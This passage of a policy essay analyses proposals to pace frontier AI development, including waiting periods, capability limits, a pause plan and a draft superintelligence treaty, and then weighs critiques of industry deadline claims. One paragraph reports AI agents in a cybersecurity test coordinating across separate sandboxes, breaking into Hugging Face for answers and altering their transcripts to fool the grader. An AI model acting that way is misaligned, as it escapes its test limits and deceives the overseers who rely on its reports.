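Amodei's fourth principle, the most original, applies when a company finishes a model that is much better at AI research than the last one. Normally, its researchers would set the model to work on its successor that day. Under Amodei's rule, they would first have to spend 60 to 90 days studying it, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* that Amodei likens the rule to a "control rod" in a reactor. Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum, so that states can be stricter.

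Anthropic has begun a voluntary version with a 14-day wait that exempts safety research. It also postponed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety or security had not improved enough by January, as The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reported.

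### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, used its own model to estimate the effects of these measures, and Lifland (2026) reports the median results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue during the delay.

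These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland suspects the last is slightly too low. But the general pattern is believable, because making researchers wait for their best tool slows every later step a little, while delaying the start of one training run lets everyone use the time to prepare a better one.

Amodei wanted a year or two, but even the legal wait would provide at most five months. The rest would have to come from the fifth principle, or from an agency willing to extend the wait substantially. His proposal is therefore weak on premise 3, the claim that a path would make society ready in time. It is much stronger on premise 4, because it gives up little and Congress could repeal it. By the earlier break-even calculation, a two-month delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.125 percentage points.

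Outsiders also have to take the voluntary measures on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The critic does believe Anthropic postponed something, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

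A law could settle the matter of trust if it arrived in time. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House committee approved 11 bills from a bipartisan AI package in July, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. The bill closest to Amodei's principles, the FRONTIER Act, had not yet had a hearing. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the process "frustratingly slow". The act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

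Some critics worry more about who would benefit from such laws. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video start-up, complained, much as Vance did, that the rules favour established firms, and added that nobody would supervise the regulator. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the first complaint by placing the lightest duties on firms that only use other companies' models. It would put little burden on a start-up like Le Pogam's, but might put more on a young rival to OpenAI.

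Amodei wants the regulator to follow a defined administrative process that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring risk is so immature. He would still let the government block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh risks to the public against their own gains.

### Limits on how capable AI may become

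The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reported that Sam Altman supported pacing in September and thought companies could begin without waiting for a new law or an antitrust exemption. That month, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model does.

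Amodei wants to slow down so that researchers have time to align AI. Altman and Brockman give a reason to limit even aligned AI, which is that people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. He would raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve.

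This proposal depends less on forecasts than a date does. If AI progress turns out to be slow, companies reach the limit later. But they need a way to tell when they have reached it, and OpenAI suggests measuring perplexity.

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually record the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and less than 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2, and over that range models went from fluent conversation to transforming mathematics and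 cybersecurity. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, so a regulator would have to guess where to set the limit.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own losses and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It describes a model only after pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This can make a model far more capable without changing the loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with ability scored on Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI:

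| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also expects companies to game the number. Worse, a limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score in unintended ways. He would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors and a waiting period.

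Pachocki had always meant perplexity to be used with other measurements, so the two companies are closer than they sound in the exchange. But neither company has proposed a first limit. Pachocki gave no number or starting date, and until the companies agree on both, the proposal cannot help anyone prepare.

### Stopping first and then negotiating

In his November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this could be done safely.

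Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, replied that the first reason only rules out a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say plainly whether a pause that everyone joined would be a good idea. If Amodei would reject that too, his case rests on the other two reasons. Mowshowitz could find no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or of how he would learn in time if it can't.

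The AI Futures Project wants a pause for almost the opposite of Amodei's reasons. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, not one or two, even if AI helps with the research. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so China has to be part of the solution. The group's plan has three stages:

1. The United States pauses AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious.
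2. It tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, America resumes development, but only as fast as it must to avoid losing. Meanwhile it tries to slow China down. The group calls this fallback Plan B.

The disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how long alignment will take. If a year or two is enough, domestic rules and a modest lead might provide that time. If it takes ten years, no country has a long enough lead, and slowing down alone only changes who takes the final risk. Neither side can prove its estimate, since nobody has aligned a superintelligence.

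Plan B makes the initial pause less of a commitment, because America could resume development. But the pause could use up the lead that Plan B depends on. America would lose little if China agreed after two months, but if Chinese negotiators stalled for a year while their laboratories caught up, America would start Plan B level with China or behind it. Going "as slowly as possible without losing" could then mean going as fast as possible. The plan therefore needs a date for giving up on the talks and a way to tell whether China is reluctant to agree or only stalling.

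### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have already drafted one of the agreements that Lifland would accept, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the development of superintelligence and of AI that comes close to it, but lets people keep using today's models.

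The draft's main limits are on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The cap is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

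To enforce this, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at full capacity would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone cheating could get there faster only by using more chips, and large clusters use a lot of power and are hard to hide.

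Counting chips alone would not be enough, because algorithms improve. If they keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. The draft therefore also bans research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They hope to check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

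The treaty's rationale does not depend on a precise date. It is that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, so countries should stop well short of the danger. The rationale also includes a reply to Bostrom's late pause and Amodei's bacteria: once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another, which is far more intrusive. But if Bostrom is right that the most useful safety research requires such a model, an early halt could last for decades without teaching researchers much.

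Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and their own view is bleaker. Under the earlier break-even calculation, whose assumptions favour speed, completely removing a 10% risk would offset about 13 years of delay. Justifying a halt of several decades would therefore require a higher risk, some weight for future generations, or AI that prevents fewer deaths. The last is quite plausible. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, removing the same risk would offset more than 130 years of delay. The draft also allows medical AI and other specialised systems, which would further reduce the loss from delay.

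### What the treaty would lock in

A treaty is a commitment too, and this one would be hard to loosen. America and China would sit on an executive council that acts only by consensus, so each could veto changes to the training limits. Even if most scientists in 2040 thought superintelligence could be built safely, either government could keep the ban in place because it feared losing ground or wanted something in return. The two governments would control the limits for every other country, at least until the council admitted new members. Researchers would also lose skills, since nobody could legally practise the banned research.

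The draft does include conditions for ending the halt, such as a several-year record of solving alignment problems and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence cautiously. It also calls for keeping the world's AI chips and monitoring them. Destroying the chips and the factories would delay cheating much longer, perhaps by a decade or more. Keeping them preserves today's services and lets countries resume development later, but it also creates the treaty's main enforcement weakness, because a government that openly quits could resume quickly.

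Scher and colleagues propose to deal with violators through sanctions and export controls and, if those fail, by disrupting the project in other ways. They acknowledge that this might not work. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built bombs. Scher and colleagues think one such failure with superintelligence would be comparable to a large nuclear war, so their agreement would need a better record than the treaty it is modeled on. They also say that the political will for their plan does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures and building up.

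Another objection is that monitoring chips and researchers would give governments tools for oppression. The drafters reply that the present course is worse, because a private company may well build superintelligence first and leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a strong reply to defenders of an unregulated race, but a weaker one to defenders of a licensed industry with public oversight, which might avoid both dangers. It also does little to reassure people who don't want the Chinese government to have a veto over research in other countries.

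### Whether the date matters to a pause

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, goes further than the treaty's drafters. She thinks people who worry about AI spend far too much time on timelines. She wants an indefinite pause on frontier models until developers can proceed safely, and she argues that this is the right request whether AGI is two years away or ten. She thinks a plan that changes with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing. She has watched people abandon good projects that would have produced results in 2029 to look for quicker and worse ones, as if work had no value unless they finished it before the median forecast date for AGI.

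Her critics reply that forecasts have persuaded officials who would otherwise be busy with something else, and that people should plan for the whole range of possible dates. Elmore's advice fits the second point fairly well, since a pause would help for most of those dates.

Members of Congress have also proposed bans that do not depend on a date. Ro Khanna wants to outlaw self-improving AI and add criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Amodei replies that self-improvement comes in degrees. AI companies have for years used AI to filter data and make their chips more efficient, so a ban has to specify how much self-improvement it forbids. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently, and WLRN reports that their definition includes systems that only match human cognitive performance. Casar renewed the call within hours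 of Amodei's November essay, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported. A permanent ban would prevent the cures as well as the danger, and unlike Elmore's pause, it would continue even after somebody showed how to proceed safely.

Elmore is right that small changes in a forecast should rarely change the policy. Large changes should, because the date affects how much a pause would sacrifice. If dangerous AI were 30 years away, a pause that began today would give up decades of benefits that a later pause could have kept. Elmore answers that the risk has been "too high and too close" for at least two years, but calling it "too close" still relies on an estimate of the date.

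## The case that deadline claims serve the companies that make them

Many of the forecasts on both sides come from people who build AI for a living. Amodei, Altman and Pachocki have a lot to gain or lose from how governments respond to their warnings, and so do the executives who warn about China. Some sociologists, campaigners and journalists consider this the most important fact about AI deadlines. Their argument has five steps:

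1. A company predicts that a powerful technology will arrive soon and that whoever gets it first will win.
2. Investors respond with money, and governments respond with contracts and exemptions from rules.
3. The money and exemptions speed up the technology.
4. People see the rapid progress and conclude that the technology was always going to arrive.
5. Proposals to slow or redirect it now seem naive, so the companies go on choosing its pace and purpose.

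Steps 2 to 4 resemble Collingridge's hedging circle. They can happen even when a chief executive sincerely believes the prediction and it turns out to be correct. The critics object mainly to step 4, where people treat the result of many human decisions as if no decision could change it.

That mistake can reverse a decision. In the earlier example, being unready meant a loss of 100, the industry-led path gave a 60% chance of being ready, and the best alternative gave 50%. If the event has a 70% chance of happening by the deadline on either path, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.4 × 100 = 28 on the industry-led path and 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 = 35 on the alternative, so the industry-led path is better by 7. But suppose the chance is 70% only because of the money and exemptions that come with the industry-led path, and would be 30% on the alternative. The alternative's expected loss is then 0.3 × 0.5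 × 100 = 15, and it is better by 13. The 70% forecast is accurate for the industry-led path in both cases. This reasoning suits a danger that the companies create better than a deadline set by a rival, because a Chinese laboratory does not need American exemptions, although it may speed up in response to an American race.

### How promises become requirements

The theory behind the five steps comes from the sociology of expectations, which studies how predictions about a technology change the behaviour of people who hear them. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that people turn promises into requirements. He followed a research project at the chemical company AKZO, where expectations shaped the agenda and protected the project. He also studied how a community formed around membrane technology while it was still mostly a promise. His largest case was the "world-wide race" for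 high-definition television, which few people now remember as a turning point in the balance of power.

Van Lente later developed the idea with Arie Rip, another Dutch scholar of technology. The process starts with a promise general enough to interest many people. Funders, users and regulators turn it into specific demands, such as a working prototype within two years. The developers gain some protection from doubters, but they are now obliged to meet those demands. If they succeed, they win more support and can promise more. Otherwise, they must explain themselves, change the promise or lose their backers.

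OpenAI's fundraising fits this pattern. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) reports that the company raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion, with the stated aim of funding AGI research. Investors who pay that price need AGI, or something almost as profitable, to arrive before they lose patience. Chip suppliers and power companies then make their own plans on the assumption that it will. Because these companies have budgeted for what began as a laboratory's hope, abandoning it would cost all of them money.

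Sociologists call expectations "performative" because describing a future leads people to do things, such as invest, that help bring it about (Nerlich, 2017). Joly and Le Renard (2021) add in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* that promises can make a new technology appear "as a necessity" and coordinate the many people whose work it requires.

But the same is true of technologies that nearly everyone is glad to have. Van Lente found promises at every stage of innovation, and nobody would pay for a vaccine trial without expecting that the vaccine might work. The cycle also includes tests that a bad promise can fail. So the theory explains how a deadline could fulfil itself, but it can't show that a particular deadline did so without evidence of how fast AI would have advanced with less money and fewer predictions.

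### Near when it helps, distant when it doesn't

Belsunces Gonçalves thinks AGI is a special case of hype, which he calls deep hype. Ordinary hype surrounds a product that has to appear fairly soon, and people lose interest if it disappoints them. Deep hype surrounds a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so almost nobody can check the promise now. He argues that uncertainty about what AGI is, what it would do, when it would come and how it would make money sustains the excitement. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI, for their partnership, as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profits.

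He argues that companies present AGI as imminent, which makes quick investment and light regulation seem necessary. They also present it as uncertain and perhaps decades away, so nobody can hold them to a date. He says the dates often shift with funding cycles and competitive pressure.

That last claim could be tested by comparing predictions with the dates of funding rounds, but Belsunces Gonçalves only lists several executives' predictions. The executives may have given different dates simply because they disagree. His better example is Altman, who said in 2025 both that the world would go on "in mostly the same way" after AGI and that AGI's effect on science might surpass everything else. Even these statements are compatible if the first is about daily life and the second is about laboratories.

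Events have also weakened the claim that nobody can check the promises. The attack on Hugging Face began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that the AI agents communicated through a software repository shared by their supposedly separate test environments, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. They then altered the transcripts of what they had done to trick the automated grader. This happened regardless of anyone's views on AGI, and by September 2027 people will also be able to judge Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents.

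### What companies gain from a race

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, argues that the idea of an AI arms race with China brings American companies support from their own government, and potentially from other governments that want to compete in AI. The idea also lets companies describe any demand for accountability as a threat to the nation. Eventually, the institute says, the companies seem too strategically important to fail, as large banks seemed too big to fail in 2008.

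The institute says that industry representatives used the race to argue against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. At first they mostly wanted the government to leave them alone. More recently, the race has been used to justify subsidies, direct investment and export controls that favour the largest firms, a change that began under President Joe Biden. The institute also says that OpenAI threatened to move its business elsewhere if the American government did not support it enough.

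But the race has not helped every company. Although companies may be the first to claim that national survival is at stake, they can't control what officials do once they believe it. Limits on exporting advanced chips closed a huge market to Nvidia, which designs them, and Oracle, which rents out computing power, and both complained. Nvidia has since encouraged countries to build their own "sovereign AI", which would require a lot of chips.

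*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, deals with predictions of superintelligence more generally. They accept that AI may have serious long-term risks. They object to the way AGI goes from being one possible outcome among several, which a government could promote or avoid, to being an assumption that limits every other choice. Officials then ask how to align the superintelligence they assume is coming, and forget to ask which kinds of AI people want and who should build them. This shift is step 4 of the critics' argument.

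They would also dislike calculations such as Bostrom's. The probability of an AI catastrophe, they point out, is a personal judgement, unlike the probability that a coin lands on heads. Multiplying it by billions of lives makes everything else seem trivial, including rights that some people think no benefit can outweigh. Because the probability is a judgement, there is good reason to try several values, as Bostrom does, and to distrust any conclusion that depends on one of them. But the calculation should still include a probability, because anyone who decides to ignore a risk has also judged how likely it is.

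Müller and Spielkamp add that distant catastrophes are convenient for companies, because profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone. Their argument omits the possibility that governments believe the warnings and act on them. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would end much of what frontier laboratories do. Investors can also react to the warnings. In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

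They also fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this idea in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. They showed people headlines about AI catastrophes, AI's present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Congress has limited time for hearings and bills, however, so talk of extinction could still distract it from present harms. The experiments also measured concern, which may not translate into support for a particular law.

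### What senators thought possible

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. She classified the witnesses by the interests they represented. Then she marked passages that expressed a general view of AI and grouped them into themes.

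Leach found that industry witnesses often expressed three beliefs that senators took up: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies that build it are advancing the country's values. Senators repeated some claims without the witnesses' qualifications. In the first hearing, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not do so. In the second, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, mentioned curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

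Leach argues that the belief in inevitability led senators to dismiss slowing AI down, although two of their own witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. William Dally of Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI to a gold rush.

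Blumenthal's remark is a small example of a prediction that helps to fulfil itself. Whether Congress would slow AI down depended partly on him, as chairman of the subcommittee responsible for AI oversight. A pause won't happen if enough senators say that it won't.

The study is weaker evidence that companies gave senators these ideas. Booker mentioned the genie in the first hearing and Dally mentioned it in the third, so Booker can't have got it from Dally's testimony. Leach doesn't say how often each theme came up or compare senators' views before and after they heard from the industry. She also says at one point that ten of sixteen participants represented industry, which doesn't match her total of 21. People who weren't selling AI also made large claims about it. The highest figure in the hearings, an estimate that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, came from Russell, a Berkeley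 professor who wanted a pause.

In the same comparison, Blumenthal complained that the gold rush had no rules and too few law enforcers, which is an argument for regulation. Believing that AI is inevitable seems to have ruled out stopping it, but it still allowed for laws about how companies build and sell it.

Leach notices that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable and also as so fragile that strict rules might stop it. The two claims are compatible if the witnesses meant that somebody will build advanced AI whatever happens, but that American rules could determine whether Americans build it. The argument then depends on what a rival would do, and it needs evidence about that rival. A senator who hears that the genie is out of the bottle should ask which AI the witness means. Dally was right that nobody can recall algorithms that researchers have already published, but a model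 that would need a new data centre and two years of work does not exist yet.

Governments have spread the same idea. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites Bareis and Katzenbach's finding that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as inevitable and disruptive. Once a government has promised to lead in AI and spent money on it, its ministers, like companies, have to deliver results to justify the spending.

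Oldenburg and Papyshev go further and claim that people who fear extinction from AI, people who want to accelerate it and critics of its present harms all treat its course as predetermined. Their own analysis, which covers one text from each group, does not support this well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, their example of those who fear extinction, wants governments to be able to switch AI development off. The Distributed AI Research Institute, their example of the critics, thinks that people can reshape or refuse AI.

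### China in the lobbying record

Companies have made similar claims about China for at least eight years, often when they faced new rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a detailed history, though most of it comes from earlier reporting. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook (now Meta), warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. He was testifying after a scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. Two years earlier, he had been trying to win over the Chinese government.

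Altman had already used a rival's progress as a deadline in private. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, he told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. This case differs from most of the others because someone who could check the factual claim did not believe it.

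In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, to tell Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were, so the veto is poor evidence that the warning about China worked.

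OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025 mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. The company used competition with China to argue for faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by government and looser copyright limits on training data. The copyright request is hard to justify by urgency alone. If negotiating with millions of authors takes too long, Congress could let companies use the material now and make them pay later. Exempting the companies from payment altogether would save them money but no more time.

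The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and let China surge ahead. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws made much the same case. The House included the moratorium in a large budget bill in May 2025. Senators from both parties objected, some because it could have overridden state laws that protect children and musicians. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

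That vote shows that invoking China does not always get companies what they want. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, described the usual view in Washington as "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The argument probably works best when the people who would lose out are not paying attention. A moratorium that cancelled laws in senators' own states gave many people a reason to pay attention.

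Transformer also reports that the data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir warned officials about China while winning defence contracts, worth $249 million to Scale in one 2022 deal and up to $10 billion to Palantir. The contracts show that the companies had a motive, but not that the warnings won them the work, since an army that really was behind China would also want to buy software.

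The publication discloses an interest of its own. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on reducing risks from AI. If Andreessen Horowitz's warnings deserve less weight because of who paid for them, the publication's claims do too, at least slightly.

### One race, opposite policies

People who benefit from a claim can still be right. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from warnings about fire, but fire is a real danger. The critics have shown that deadline claims are useful to the people who make them, but they would need separate evidence to show that the claims are false.

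Companies with opposed interests also use the same claim. Anthropic says that the race with China requires tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia calls the controls misguided and says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Biden's officials followed something like the first view, and Trump's have leaned towards the second. An industry with a single interest would probably have settled on one policy.

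Anthropic and Nvidia share premise 1, but each fills in premise 3 with a path that suits it. This difference makes it less likely that companies invented the race together, but it also makes the race less useful as a guide to policy. The choice of path also depends on China's actual strategy, and Transformer argues that China is more interested in using AI across its economy than in racing to AGI.

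### When the companies asked to slow down

Until 2026, critics could say that companies always used deadline claims to argue for more money and fewer rules. Then Amodei called for pacing AI development, several of his competitors agreed, and the government refused. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued against the companies' call for restraint with a deadline claim of his own, saying that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", WYSO reported.

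Many people concluded that the companies were still serving themselves. The Straits Times reported that Sacks called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to keep out competitors. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reported that Vice President Vance found it "a little bit weird" that companies were begging for regulation and compared their request to a Trojan horse. The American Conservative agreed with Sacks and predicted a cartel.

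The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* welcomed the call but suspected an attempt to pre-empt real regulation with an oversight body that companies would control. Amodei's September essay does not fit that suspicion well, since he wrote that the most effective way to slow the industry was regulation covering every American frontier company. But the Tribune is right that someone must choose the outside evaluators, and that a company has an obvious interest in who they are.

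*Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who thought that both sides were pretending. They describe Amodei's call for a slowdown and Trump's refusal as parts of one American effort to contain China. A theory about motives that explains both a request and its rejection can't help anyone decide whether the request was sensible. Western critics should also avoid treating calls for speed and calls for delay alike as proof that a company is selfish, because then the company's behaviour is no longer evidence of its motives.

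The charge of protecting incumbents is still serious, because a rule that freezes progress at today's level would preserve the lead of whoever is ahead. But Trump said strong regulation would drive the leading companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks said it would protect them from competition. A rule might do either, depending on how Congress wrote it, but is unlikely to do both to the same company. Musk also supported the call, although his company competes with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *The AI safety debate* in The Indian Express, Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown and said companies already had strong incentives to make their systems safe.

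Sacks also accused the companies of fearing lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. This is probably true of some of them. But a company worries about such a lawsuit only if it thinks the attack could happen, so the selfish motive is some evidence of danger.

The people who refused the slowdown also have interests. Transformer reports that Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and Musk's xAI, and that Trump's inauguration fund took $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and from Altman personally. Jensen Huang, who dismisses the risks as overblown, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that faster development requires.

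### Evidence that would separate sincere from strategic urgency

A warning is informative to the extent that the speaker would have kept quiet if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that dangerous AI is a year away. Suppose also that warnings help a company raise money, so it would issue one with 90% probability if the claim were true and 80% if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the warning should raise the listener's estimate only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. If warnings instead frightened the company's customers, so that it would issue one with only 20% probability if the claim were false, the estimate should rise to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%.

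So it matters whether those who issue a warning also give something up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning after its security incidents, and delaying a share sale is also expensive. These actions are better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but they are not conclusive, since a company might also delay a share sale because it expects a better price later.

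TechRadar pointed out in September that no company backing the slowdown had named a future model that would arrive later because of it, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models that month. Anthropic partly answered this in November by postponing its next pretraining run, though Lifland's estimate of the effect suggests that the company gave up fairly little by doing so.

People who give up more are easier to believe. The Tribune mentions an Anthropic engineer who resigned and puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of the decade above 10%. Academics such as David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who told The Indian Express that he wants an indefinite international moratorium, have no model to sell. They may have other biases, such as attachment to positions they have held for years.

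A company's private records would be even better evidence of whether it believes its deadline claims. If its internal forecasts and long-term contracts assume the same dates as its public statements, it probably does. If it tells investors that growth will be smooth for ten years while telling regulators that everything changes in two, it is misleading at least one of them. Researchers could also collect each executive's predictions and check whether the predicted dates move closer before funding rounds and important votes, as Belsunces Gonçalves's theory implies. If the dates moved mainly after new technical results, that would suggest the predictions are sincere.

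Finally, officials can ask whether the company would accept a response to the deadline that does not strengthen its position. For example, a company that wants oversight because it says danger is close should accept evaluators it did not choose. If it wants an exemption because it says AGI will arrive by 2028, it should accept one that expires that year.

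## How reliable the dates have been

An executive can sincerely believe a date and still be wrong. People who argue about AI timelines also predict dates for three different kinds of event. The first is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems researchers use to test AI. The second is a general ability, such as AGI. The third is an effect on society, such as a change in employment, medicine or military power. Deadline arguments are nearly always about effects on society, but much of the evidence that these effects are near comes from benchmarks.

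### Why scores are easier to predict than effects

Around the end of 2024, 421 people, most of them early in AI careers, forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the outcomes:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
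| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, although they were too cautious about cybersecurity. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of three, so they weren't consistently too excited or too sceptical. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. Predicting benchmark scores accurately a year ahead is therefore little reason to trust one forecaster's date for AGI over another's.

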